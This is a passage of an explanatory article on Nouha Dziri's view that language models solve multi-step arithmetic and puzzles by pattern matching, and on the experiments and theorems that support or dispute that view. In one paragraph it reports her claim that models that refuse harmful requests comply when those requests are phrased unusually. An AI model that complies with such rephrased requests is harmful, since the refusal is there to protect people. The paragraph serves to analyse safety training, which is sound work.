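# Nouha Dziri's view that language models match patterns rather than reason, and the replies to it

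## What Dziri claims about reasoning in language models

Nouha Dziri is a computer scientist who studies the reasoning abilities and failures of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2023 she has argued that these models often solve multi-step problems by matching patterns in their training text, without working out a general method, and that making them bigger may not fix this.

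Dziri earned her doctorate in 2022 at the University of Alberta, where she worked on reducing hallucination, the tendency of conversational models to state falsehoods fluently. She worked at Google Research, Microsoft Research and the Montreal institute Mila before joining the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle. On her homepage in late 2024, she described herself as co-leading safety and post-training there for OLMo, an openly released language model. (In post-training, developers shape how a model responds to people after it has learned from a mass of text.) Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, described her as a senior research scientist in May 2026, when she hosted an online talk, Beaudoin's *Could phenomenal reports lead to better multiagent collaboration?* (2026). She builds language models as well as criticising them, and most of her criticism is about what would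 have to change for them to work better.

### Training, and what would count as reasoning

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a text. After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct word slightly more likely. Developers repeat this over a large part of the internet. They can then fine-tune the model by training it further on a narrower set of examples. Nearly all current models use the transformer, a neural-network design that weighs the earlier words of a text against one another to predict the next. This training doesn't require the model to learn correct methods. The model may learn a method that helps with prediction, or it may instead learn a simpler pattern that predicts nearly as well.

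Seven concert tickets at $29 each cost 7 × 29 dollars. A person multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6, multiplies 7 by 2 to get 14, and adds the 6 to get 203. This is a *compositional task*, a problem solved by combining the answers to smaller problems. *Systematic reasoning* means applying a general procedure correctly to any instance, so someone who can price seven tickets at $29 can also price 4,816 tickets at $7,325, though it takes more steps. *Pattern matching* means producing an answer from its resemblance to training examples, without applying a general rule. The text "7 × 29 = 203" may have appeared in a model's training data. Or the model may combine looser regularities, such as that a 7 times a 9 ends in 3 and that seven times nearly thirty is about 210, but these fit 213 as well as 203.

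A pattern matcher and a systematic reasoner both look competent on small, familiar sums. Researchers therefore test models on *out-of-distribution* problems, which differ from the training examples in a defined way, such as having more digits. To do this, testers need to know what the training examples were, and for most commercial models nobody outside the company does. *Scaling* means improving models by adding parameters, data or computation. Evidence that adding one of these fails to help is not evidence about the others.

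### What she asserts, what she hedges and what others added

People attribute three claims to Dziri, and each needs very different evidence. The mildest is that language models often match patterns. A stronger claim is that training on more examples does not by itself teach a model the general procedure. The strongest is that the transformer architecture cannot reason systematically, however it is trained.

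Dziri asserts more or less outright that models often match patterns. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Pittsburgh in October 2023, she asked whether the failures of language models on trivial problems were incidental or pointed to something deeper. She answered that transformers reduce multi-step reasoning to "linearized subgraph matching", her team's name for solving a problem by recalling pieces of computation that appeared as text in training. She wrote that they do this "without necessarily developing systematic problem-solving skills", which allows that such skills do develop in some cases. She was blunter in *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, a Quanta Magazine article of January 2025. There she said that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was "mimicking something that it has seen" when it failed on one kind of logic puzzle at sizes larger than its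 training examples.

Six months earlier, Dziri had given some of her grounds for this to the science journalist Ananya. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* (July 2024), Ananya described how Dziri's team checked each sub-step of a model's multiplications and found correct final answers after wrong intermediate ones. Dziri took this to confirm that the model sometimes relies on memorization. This is decent evidence, since the correct answers are unlikely to have come from the wrong steps, but their actual source still has to be inferred. Dziri acknowledged to Ananya that without the original training data, she and her colleagues do not know how the models do the task.

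She also asserts, this time on the basis of particular experiments, that more examples do not by themselves teach a model the procedure. In 2023 her team fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications, and it still failed on number sizes outside that set. If models were truly reasoning, Dziri told Quanta Magazine, "they should get the implicit algorithm". This argument is stronger the more surprising the failure is. She told Ananya that her team had made a "simple assumption" that a method people find easy to follow should come fairly naturally to a model trained on human language. Someone who doubts the assumption can accept the result and conclude only that this model, trained in this way on these examples, did not find the schoolbook method. Dziri's claim is only about adding examples, so it leaves open whether another kind of training would work.

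Dziri hedges her claims about the architecture. She told Quanta Magazine that on hard tasks, models "might not be able to reason beyond what they have seen" in training. She then qualified this further, saying "or at least they do an approximation, and that approximation can be wrong." This is a much weaker claim than saying that models cannot reason, because it allows that they may reason approximately and sometimes make mistakes.

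Dziri came closest to the strong claim in 2023, when she wrote in the abstract for her Pittsburgh talk of theoretical arguments that "Transformers' performance will rapidly decay" as tasks grow more complex. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the talk, says instead in its published abstract that "autoregressive generations' performance can rapidly decay". This version changes "will" to "can" and replaces the Transformer architecture with a way of producing text, one word after another with each depending on those before. The published wording is the better guide to what she and her co-authors were prepared to defend. Even in the stronger wording, she predicts that accuracy will fall, not that any task is impossible.

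The phrase "hard limit" comes from Quanta Magazine, which put it in the line under the headline. The statement near the end of the article that language models "are fundamentally matching the patterns they've seen" is also the magazine's wording. The magazine wrote that Dziri's team had shown models to be "fundamentally limited" at compositional reasoning, but it meant models that have *only* learned to predict the next word. This leaves out models that developers have gone on to train with rewards for correct answers.

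The claim of hard limits rests mostly on other people's work. Binghui Peng, then a doctoral student at Columbia University, and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer, while modern models have dozens. They proved that it cannot solve the compositional task if it has fewer parameters than the number of bits needed to represent the possible questions. For deeper transformers, they at first relied on an unproved conjecture from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. In December 2024, Peng and colleagues posted a proof for multilayer transformers that did not need the conjecture.

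These theorems are sound, but they don't establish what Dziri's experiments suggest. They imply that for a transformer of any given size, some compositional problem is too big. Peng told Quanta Magazine that larger models can solve much harder problems, and that the trouble returns only if the problems grow as well. The theorem could hold for a model that multiplies every pair of numbers anyone will ever need to multiply. Dziri's models failed at multiplications that a patient child can finish, and that kind of failure may well be fixable. For example, according to the same article, Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland and his colleagues tagged each digit with its position, trained a transformer on additions of up to 20 digits, and got 98% accuracy on 100-digit additions, compared with about 3% without the tags. Addition is easier than multiplication, but this improvement didn't require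 replacing the transformer with another kind of network.

### The Generative AI Paradox

Dziri also co-wrote *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), which starts from the observation that models produce text and images beyond most people's abilities but make errors that few people would make. Dziri and her co-authors asked whether a model's ability to produce something depends on understanding it, as they believe it does in people.

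They turned this into a comparison that one can measure. Let g be a score for producing good answers on some task t, and u a score for understanding them. The hypothesis is then

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

where ε is some reasonably large margin. In words: take a person and a model who are equally good at producing answers, and the person will understand the answers markedly better.

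The paper measured understanding in two ways. In one, a model that could write an answer to a question had to pick the right answer from a list. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summarization, common sense and inference, and paid crowdworkers to do the same picking and to judge the written answers. On 10 of the 13, at least one model wrote better answers than people did but was worse at picking the right one; on 7, this was true of both models. When asked to choose the right summary of a news article, GPT-4 scored 100% if the wrong summaries were off topic but 19% if they were subtly wrong, while people's accuracy stayed high.

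In the other test, a model wrote a passage, crowdworkers confirmed that the passage was sound, and the model then answered questions about it. The model often made mistakes, and people answered the same questions more accurately. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who build a house after years of sketching designs, and then said that the story mentioned only one sketched design.

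The language results are fairly persuasive about the models of 2023, but they have some weaknesses. Dziri and her co-authors assumed, without testing it, that people can answer questions about their own writing. In the image experiments, Midjourney made the pictures and different systems interpreted them, so a gap there cannot show that any single model fails to understand what it makes. Yanai Elazar, a colleague of Dziri's at Ai2, told Ananya that a good score on a dataset shows only that a model does well on that dataset. If so, a bad score deserves the same caution, and one of the 13 datasets, HellaSwag, tests only whether a model can pick the likeliest ending to a scenario. An earlier 2023 paper by Aman Madaan and colleagues, including Dziri, also pointed the other way, because models in it criticised and improved their own drafts.

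*The Generative AI Paradox* proposes an explanation that repeats Dziri's pattern-matching claim, this time drawing on essays and summaries instead of arithmetic. Training rewards a model for reproducing text like the text it has seen, and rewards understanding only where understanding helps with that. A model has also read far more than any person (the paper estimates that an average reader would need over 32 years to read Wikipedia alone), so it can often reuse a solution where a person would have to work one out. The paper offers this explanation as a hypothesis, which its experiments did not test. Dziri herself connected the two lines of work in a May 2024 Cambridge lecture on the limits of transformers, *What it can create, it may not understand* (Dziri, 2024).

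### Her position in 2025 and 2026

Dziri continued to speak regularly about the limits of transformers. That was the title of her March 2025 episode of the podcast Women in AI Research, which covered reasoning, factuality and ethics, and her own list of talks includes a lecture on the subject as late as September 2025. But her emphasis shifted toward reliability. In May 2025 she gave a talk called "Does Scaling Guarantee Trustworthy LLMs?" at an event of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. In the abstract, she granted that scaling had produced the most capable language models in history and that their step-by-step reasoning was impressive. She objected that they remain brittle, failing unexpectedly on simple tasks as complexity rises, and that nobody has reliable ways to understand or control them. Denying that scale *guarantees* reliability is a much weaker claim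 than saying that scale cannot produce reasoning.

In January 2025 Dziri was asking whether models were "doing true reasoning", but by the spring of 2026 she seems to have stopped treating reasoning as something a model either has or lacks. The fullest account of her later view is in *Towards Trustworthy LLMs* (Bochman, 2026), a set of notes on a keynote she gave that April, and the wording is the note-taker's. According to the notes, she places models on a spectrum between pattern matching and genuine novelty. She counts pattern matching as a form of reasoning, but not one sufficient for creativity or for going far beyond the training data. Models can solve Olympiad-style mathematics problems and still fail at many-digit arithmetic without a calculator, which she attributed largely to weak out-of-distribution generalization.

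In the keynote, Dziri also added a second standard, efficiency. Bochman records her as defining reasoning as drawing conclusions *efficiently* by composing learned concepts, with less data, smaller models and less brute-force memorization. She therefore called for "smarter scaling". The definition is defensible, since people do learn long multiplication from a few dozen examples, but it also makes her view harder to refute. If a model trained on most of the internet solved every problem put to it, that would answer her worry about going beyond the training data but not her worry about efficiency.

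### Why she thinks it matters in practice

"The general public doesn't care whether it's doing reasoning or not," Dziri told Quanta Magazine, but she thinks the question matters for the people who build the models. If they can work out how a model performs a task, she said, "we can probably fix them"; otherwise, it becomes very hard to do anything. She considers test scores a poor substitute for this understanding, because a model that scores 100% "might give us a false illusion about their capabilities", she told Ananya. A developer who sees a perfect score has no reason to look for the inputs on which the model will fail.

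She applies the same reasoning to safety, which was her job at Ai2. According to Bochman, she argued in the 2026 keynote that models refuse an obviously harmful request but comply when it is phrased unusually, and that this too is shallow pattern recognition failing out of distribution. If she is right, training a model on more examples of refusals will protect it against attacks that resemble those examples but not reliably against others, much as training GPT-3 on more three-digit problems did not enable it to solve longer ones. The parallel is plausible, but a refusal can't be checked against an algorithm, as multiplication can.

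Dziri's view that fixing a model requires knowing how it works is probably too strong as a general rule. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, let GPT-4 solve more kinds of problems before researchers could explain why it helped.

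## The 2023 multiplication and puzzle experiments

Most of the evidence behind Dziri's view comes from *Faith and Fate*, which she and 15 co-authors presented in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They hypothesized that transformers solve compositional tasks by matching pieces of computation from training, and that small errors accumulate until the models almost always fail on long problems. They ran the tests between January and May 2023, on models that are now several generations old.

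### A calculation as a graph

To measure how hard a problem is, and to see where a model goes wrong in it, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a *computation graph*. Each node is an intermediate value, and each arrow shows what that value came from. For 7 × 49, the graph starts from three digits and builds up in layers:

| Layer | Values | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 4, 9 | the digits in the question |
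| 1 | 63, 28 | 7 × 9 and 7 × 4 |
| 2 | 3 and 6, 8 and 2 | the last digit and the carry of 63, then of 28 |
| 3 | 14 | 6 + 8 |
| 4 | 4 and 1 | the last digit and the carry of 14 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 + 1 |
| 6 | 343 | joining 3, 4 and 3 |

A node's layer is the length of the longest chain of arrows from an input to that node. The *reasoning depth* is the highest layer in the graph, which is 6 in this example. Longer numbers make the graph deeper, because there are more carries to pass along, and wider, because there are more values to keep track of at once. The team measured width by dividing the number of nodes by the depth, which gives 14/6 ≈ 2.3 here.

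A graph can also be written out as a *scratchpad*, a worked solution in text that lists each value after the values it depends on. The team used scratchpads to teach models the steps and to check the steps that models wrote.

Dziri and her colleagues chose three tasks that can be solved exactly by following a set procedure. The first was multiplying numbers of up to five digits. The second was a logic puzzle in which clues about a row of houses determine who lives in each one, what car they drive and so on. In the third, a model had to pick numbers from a list to get the highest total without picking two that were next to each other. From the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the right choice is 3 and 5.

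### How the models did

GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. Quanta Magazine reported that it solved all the house puzzles with two houses and two attributes per house, 10% of those with four of each, and none with five of each. Adding solved multiplications to the prompt made little difference. Adding full scratchpads raised GPT-4's accuracy on three-digit numbers from 59% to 92%, but according to Dziri and colleagues, its accuracy stayed near zero on the hardest problems.

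To test whether the models had seen too few examples, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications, which covered nearly every problem up to three digits by three and four digits by two. GPT-3 became almost perfect on new problems of those sizes but scored 2% on four digits by three. The team also fine-tuned it on scratchpads, with numbers up to three digits by two, and it was again near perfect on familiar sizes and failed on larger ones. The puzzles and the list task gave similar results.

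Fine-tuning GPT-3 on every multiplication of the larger sizes was too expensive. Dziri and colleagues estimated that there are about 9.1 billion multiplications up to five digits by five. Fine-tuning on them would have cost $12 million, or $700 million with scratchpads. The 2% is striking because someone who knows the rule needs none of those examples.

GPT-3 reads text in chunks that can contain several digits, which might have caused its failure by obscuring the columns. To test this, the team trained a smaller model, GPT-2 XL, from scratch on 90 million problems up to four digits by four, with every digit as its own chunk. It still failed on three-digit numbers. Unlike GPT-3's failure, this one was on problems within the range of the new model's training.

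The other possibility was *grokking*, a sudden rise to high performance after a long stretch of training with little visible progress. The team kept training GPT-3 for 420,000 steps on questions and answers, at a cost of $50,000, and for 30,000 steps on scratchpads, at a cost of $40,000. Neither model improved on larger problems. This is weak evidence that grokking would never happen, because the runs made 60 and 40 passes through the data, compared with thousands in the experiments that first showed grokking, and neither run used reinforcement learning.

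### The evidence for subgraph matching

GPT-3's failure on larger problems shows that it had not learned the general rule, but not what it was doing instead. The team proposed that it was doing linearized subgraph matching, which means recalling computations seen in training.

They tested this on the fine-tuned GPT-3. For each value the model wrote out in a calculation, they counted how often the piece made up of that value and everything that led to it occurred in the training data. In 7 × 49, for example, the piece that ends in 14 includes 63, 28, the carry 6 and the digit 8. In both multiplication and the list task, these pieces were significantly more common in the training data when the model's final answer was right than when it was wrong.

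This is a correlation, as Dziri and colleagues acknowledged. They could not check whether GPT-3 used the pieces it had seen, because they had no access to the models' activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer. Some other feature could make a problem both easier and more likely to contain common pieces. A person doing long multiplication also recalls 7 × 9 = 63 from memory. Reusing small pieces is therefore compatible with following a rule, and only a dependence on large pieces is evidence against it.

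Right answers that follow wrong steps are better evidence. After GPT-3 was fine-tuned on scratchpads, 82.3% of its correct answers to four-digit by two-digit problems, which were outside its training range, included at least one wrong step. Dziri and colleagues suggested that the model might have seen these questions with their answers before fine-tuning, since its original training text probably gives products without the steps much more often than with them. But the model might also have computed some products internally, which later experiments showed small transformers can do.

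Partly correct answers gave another clue. The team calculated how much each input digit reveals about each output digit, using

(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about an output digit Y, and H(Y|X) is what remains of it once the input digits X are known. A score of 0 means that X reveals nothing about Y, and 1 means that X settles it. The last digits of two numbers settle the last digit of their product, with a score of 1. The two first digits go a long way towards its first digit, at 0.79. But the two last digits reveal little about the second-to-last digit, at about 0.10. GPT-4's answers followed these scores. With five-digit numbers it got the first and last digits right essentially every time and the last two digits 63% of the time, while almost never getting the whole product. It had apparently learned shortcuts for the ends of the answer, and no shortcut works for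 the middle.

The team also classified the errors in the models' written steps, distinguishing *local errors* (wrong steps from correct values) from *propagation errors* (correct steps from wrong values). Propagation errors were usually more common, so the team concluded that models can perform single steps but "fail to plan and compose" them. This doesn't follow, because one early slip can cause many propagation errors. A model that correctly carries a wrong number forward is still following the plan, so what needs explaining is why it made the first slip.

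*Faith and Fate* also did not define pattern matching exactly. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) did so in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. Suppose two fragments of input always led to the same output in training whenever the rest of the input was the same. A pattern matcher can then swap one for the other in a new input. The *coverage* of the data is the set of inputs that such swaps can reach from the training examples, and pattern matching works only inside it. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on random lookup tables, where swapping was the only thing to learn. Accuracy stayed at chance (1 in 50) outside the coverage. Inside it, accuracy rose with the number of training contexts in which two fragments had led to the same output.

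So the data determine how far pattern matching alone can go, whatever the size of the model. It is harder to say whether GPT-3 was confined to pattern matching, because multiplication, unlike a random table, has many regularities to discover, such as a × b = b × a. Chang and colleagues point out that earlier behavioural studies often failed to separate success through pattern matching from success through the use of such regularities.

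### How errors accumulate

Dziri and colleagues backed their second hypothesis with mathematics. Suppose that a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and that the errors are independent. The probability that n steps are all correct is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With n = 100, the chance that all n steps are correct is 37% if ε = 0.01 and 90% if ε = 0.001. For any fixed ε above zero, this chance shrinks towards zero as n grows. The calculation applies to the width of a multiplication, since multiplying by an n-digit number takes n separate multiplications by a single digit.

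The depth of a calculation is different, because each step works on the result of the one before. Let s_n be the probability that the value is right after n steps, and let c be the highest probability that a step turns a wrong value back into the right one. A right value stays right with probability 1 − ε, so

s_n ≤ (1 − ε)s_(n−1) + c(1 − s_(n−1)) = (1 − ε − c)s_(n−1) + c

To find where this settles, set s_n and s_(n−1) to the same value s. Then s(ε + c) = c, and the long-run ceiling on accuracy is c/(c + ε). (The informal statements in the body of the paper contain slips, including one that has the probability of error falling as n grows. The recurrence here is from the proof in the appendix.)

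The ceiling depends heavily on c. With ε = 0.01, it is 9% if c = 0.001 and 90% if c = 0.09. The pessimistic conclusion therefore holds only if recovery is much rarer than error. Dziri and colleagues justified this assumption by arguing that a model working from a wrong number could reach the right result only by luck, which is unlikely when there are many possible results. This assumption is reasonable for a model that writes each line once, but not for one that checks its work, as later reasoning models do.

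The mathematics applies to people as well as transformers. A person multiplying with a pencil also makes occasional slips and would fail at a long enough problem. People manage ordinary multiplications because their per-step error rate, ε, is small and they check their work. The theorems describe what happens for a given ε, but they don't show how far better training could reduce it.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, drew an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. A model with a per-step error rate of ε can complete about ln(0.5)/ln(1 − ε) steps before its chance of a perfect run falls to 50%. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that number from 69 to 693, so an improvement that would barely show up on a short test makes the feasible task ten times longer.

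They also tested whether the error rate is constant. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The task required no planning, and nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first word. Yet the accuracy of even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. This supports the view that long tasks can fail through slips in execution, without any failure of planning. When the researchers planted mistakes in the earlier turns, the models made more mistakes of their own. The 2023 formula leaves out this effect, and bigger models were no less prone to it. Models that reasoned in writing before answering did not show the effect, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn.

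Others disagree about how general the decay is. Arbuzov and Dong (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only 5% to 10% of the words or word fragments in a text depend on distant context, and that reliability depends on those few. This is more reassuring about essays than about multiplication, where almost every digit matters. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) does derive exponential decay, but from an assumed loss at every step. Even under that assumption, splitting the work into segments with resets limits the decay.

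### Repairs to transformer arithmetic

If subgraph matching were simply how transformers work, modest changes to their input or training should not turn failure into success, but one such change did so for addition. Goldstein's group tagged each digit by its position, which let models trained on 20-digit examples solve 100-digit sums. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) calls these tags Abacus embeddings. Every units digit gets the same tag, every tens digit gets the next one, and so on. During training the tags started from a random number, so that even short sums exposed the model to high tags. The training took only a day on a single graphics processor.

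Multiplication improved less. McLeish and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy for numbers of up to 15 digits, but those were the longest in training. This accuracy is still hard to explain as recall of large pieces, because the training set had 20 million examples and there are nearly 10³⁰ pairs of 15-digit numbers. Training can have covered only a tiny fraction of the products, or even of the partial products.

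Alexis Gallagher (2024), of the AI company Answer.AI, raised this difficulty in an otherwise sympathetic essay, *Faith and Fate: Transformers as fuzzy pattern matchers*. Gallagher found it often more accurate to think of models as search engines that combine rough matches than as systematic workers, but asked why, if this is a general limitation, such a specific fix would work for addition and not for multiplication.

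Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) answer the second question well in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*. Each digit of a product depends on products of digit pairs and on carries from the digits to its right. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the last digit depends on one such pair, while the fourth from the right depends on ten. Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 of these problems in the ordinary way. It got about 81% of individual digits right but under 1% of whole answers. It learned the digits at the ends first and never learned the middle ones, much like the pattern in GPT-4's wrong answers two years earlier. A 12-layer model did no better.

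They then trained the same two-layer network successfully in two ways. In the first, the training examples at first included written steps, and the researchers removed a few more each round until only the question and answer remained. The network then solved new problems with 100% accuracy without writing any steps. In the second, they added a training target, the running sum behind each digit, and the network reached 99% accuracy. They found that one layer of the first network computed and stored products of digit pairs, and the next layer retrieved the ones needed.

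That is a procedure, and the network had learned it from about 0.1% of the possible problems. It also supports Dziri and colleagues' 2023 concession that a transformer can in principle express all their tasks. The obstacle was that ordinary training didn't find the solution. But Bai and colleagues worked only with four-digit numbers, so their repairs don't show whether a transformer can go from short multiplications to longer ones, which GPT-3 failed to do.

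Training seems to favour whatever is easiest to learn from the data, as Dziri's team had suspected. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), transformers trained to multiply a 50-digit number by a single digit learned from both ends at once, instead of from right to left as people do. Their progress tracked statistical correlations in the examples.

Bai and colleagues blame the difficulty on long-range dependency, the need to combine digits that are far apart in the text. Wei (2026) replies in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that the distance comes from writing the problem on one line. Wei laid out the digit products on a grid, where each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. After training on binary numbers of up to 6 digits, a 321-parameter network that repeatedly applies one local rule made no errors at any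 length tested, up to 4,096 digits.

Multiplication looks easy in Wei's result in large part because of how Wei set up the problem. The layout already contained all the digit products, and the training examples showed the correct next state of the grid at every step. Small transformers with the same layout and training also learned the single step perfectly, but their accuracy collapsed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. This suggests that part of the trouble with longer numbers lies in the architecture.

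The format of the written steps also matters. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), small models wrote out the partial products correctly but still scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication, because the format made them add as many as nine numbers in one step. For 983 × 43, one model listed six correct terms but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. The 2023 scratchpads had a similar weakness, because their last line added all the partial products at once. Dziri and colleagues had tried several versions and kept the best, but they acknowledged that other formats might work better.

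## Chain of thought and reasoning models, 2024 to mid-2025

A transformer sends every word through the same fixed number of layers before it picks the next one, whether the question is 7 × 9 or 4,816 × 7,325. If the model writes down intermediate steps, it can read them back and build on them, so a longer problem gets more computation. This suggests that some of Dziri's 2023 results may have another explanation, which is that models that had to answer at once didn't have enough computation to carry out a procedure. Several groups have worked out mathematically what transformers can do with and without intermediate steps.

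### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied questions such as "what is the profession of John's mother?". The prompt first lists everyone's mother and then each mother's profession, so the model has to compose two functions, mother-of and profession-of. They proved that a single layer cannot do this reliably if

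H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

Here n is the number of entries in each list, H is the number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that gather information from other words), d is how many numbers each head passes on, and p is the number of bits in each of those numbers. The left side is how much information the layer can carry from the list of professions to the position where it must answer, and the right side is how much is needed to describe the whole list. The layer has to carry the whole list because it looks up the mother and the professions at the same time, so it can't use the mother's identity to select one profession.

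A layer with 96 heads that each pass on 128 numbers of 16 bits can carry about 198,000 bits, so the theorem applies only to lists of more than about 14,000 people. Even then, the theorem never guarantees an error rate above one third. It also cannot explain why GPT-4, which has many layers, failed at four-digit multiplication.

For deeper transformers, Peng and colleagues relied on conjectures about computer memory. A transformer with any fixed number of layers can be simulated with very little memory, while evaluating an arbitrary circuit of arithmetic operations probably needs more. Since multiplication can be drawn as such a circuit, they wrote that their theorem "goes a long way towards explaining" the failures that Dziri's team had found. That claim is too strong, because the theorem relies on the difficulty of evaluating arbitrary circuits, and multiplication is one very regular circuit.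 *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) points out that integer multiplication belongs to TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, so the argument from fixed depth doesn't rule out multiplication by transformers.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, gave the later proof that needs no conjecture. It shows that a transformer with L layers cannot apply L functions in sequence if

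Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt. With two layers, the exponent is 1/256. A tiny model with Hdp = 1,000 is then guaranteed to fail only on prompts longer than 10⁷⁶⁸ words, so the theorem says nothing about prompts that anyone could write. The paper also proves that one extra layer makes the task easy, and that a transformer with a single layer can do it by writing down L intermediate results. The limit applies only to models that answer without writing steps.

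### What written steps add

The result that Haotian Ye described to Quanta Magazine comes from *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which Ye co-wrote. The researchers studied two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. To keep the mathematics simple, they used arithmetic modulo a prime number, which has only finitely many numbers, so each can be a single symbol. They also assumed that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth may grow slowly with the input. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it.

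Under these assumptions, no transformer of fixed depth can answer such problems directly at every length, unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length. With written steps, a transformer of constant size is enough. Feng and colleagues constructed one with five layers for the expressions and one with four for the equations. Each step does one operation and copies the rest, so (2 + 3) × 4 − 1 becomes 5 × 4 − 1, then 20 − 1, then 19. Each step is simple, and the depth of the whole computation grows with the number of steps.

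They proved a similar result for a broad class of problems that dynamic programming can solve. This method solves small subproblems in order and reuses their answers. Dziri's task of picking numbers from a list can be solved this way. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰, while with unlimited steps they can simulate any computer program. But Peng and colleagues proved that when a function must be applied many times, the number of steps a single layer needs grows at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)).

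These theorems describe what a transformer can do with some setting of its parameters. Feng and colleagues chose the parameters by hand, but training may lead to a shortcut instead. Ye also warned in Quanta Magazine that the result doesn't mean real models will solve such problems. For example, Bai and colleagues' two-layer multiplication network was large enough to represent the solution, but ordinary training did not find it.

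Feng and colleagues also trained small transformers. Those that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on worked steps solved the tasks and did well on inputs longer than those in their training data. Dziri's fine-tuned GPT-3 also trained on worked steps, but it failed on longer multiplications. So written steps can make a general procedure learnable, but they don't guarantee that a model learns one.

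### Whether this is only more pattern matching

Quanta Magazine concluded in January 2025 that chain of thought "simply extends" language models' "ability to do more sophisticated pattern matching". If any success can count as sophisticated pattern matching, no observation could refute this claim. It can be tested under a stricter definition, such as the one by Chang and colleagues, in which pattern matching works only on inputs that can be reached by swapping familiar fragments.

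A researcher could test the magazine's claim by training a model on a fully known set of short problems and letting it write out steps on problems well outside that set. If accuracy fell only as fast as occasional slips would predict, the model would be applying a procedure, and the claim would be false of that model. If accuracy collapsed just past the training length, the claim would stand. Feng and colleagues' results on longer inputs are evidence against the claim, and Dziri's experiment with GPT-3 is evidence for it. The claim is probably wrong as a statement about all transformers, but it may well be right about many particular models.

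Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* supports Dziri's view by arguing that a model can split a big calculation into small ones only if its training data include many examples of this. But children also learn long multiplication from worked examples, so the relevant question is how far a learner can go afterwards.

### OpenAI o1 and long multiplication

Until 2024, models mostly wrote chains of thought because a prompt asked for them or because they had trained on worked solutions. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught o1 to "think productively using its chain of thought". In this kind of training, a model attempts problems, and the attempts that earn rewards become more likely. OpenAI reported that o1 improved steadily with more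 of this training and with more time to think about each question, but it did not fully disclose the training method or data.

In Dziri's 2023 experiments, GPT-3 learned by imitating answers or worked steps, so the results did not cover o1, which was trained with rewards for correct answers. Such rewards can teach a model to check its work.

OpenAI reported that o1 scored among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying exam for the national mathematics Olympiad. But Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist, told the University of Waterloo that o1 struggled to multiply numbers of more than nine digits, while its predecessor GPT-4o had struggled with four. AIhub republished the interview in November 2024 as *Why ChatGPT struggles with math*. Deng argued that a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily move on to ten, so a model that can't has not grasped the principle.

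The improvement was larger than it sounds, because multiplying nine-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 81 single-digit products, compared with 16 for four-digit numbers. Deng's argument also depends on how o1 failed. A sudden drop in accuracy at ten digits would suggest that it had learned to multiply only numbers of certain lengths, whereas a gradual decline would fit a sound method with occasional errors. The interview doesn't give accuracy by length, so it's unclear which happened.

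Newer models have reached or passed o1's reported limit. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test, gave 67 models one multiplication problem at each of seven sizes, five times each. In May 2025 no model solved the largest problem, which multiplied two nine-digit numbers. In June 2026 GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. The comparison is rough because a rounding error had corrupted the expected answer to the largest problem in the first run. That problem was also 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, a curiosity whose answer may well appear in training data. Still, the three models did equally well on less memorable numbers of six and seven digits.

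Dziri published the blog post "Have o1 Models Cracked Human Reasoning?" in the month of o1's release. She gave a much fuller answer nine months later, with new experiments.

### OMEGA

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, built a mathematics test to find out how far a model can go beyond what it has practised. Dziri supervised the work jointly with Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. A program generates the problems from 40 templates, spread over arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic puzzles, and also computes the answers. Because each template calls for a particular method, the researchers know what a model has practised in the experiment. They tested three kinds of generalization:

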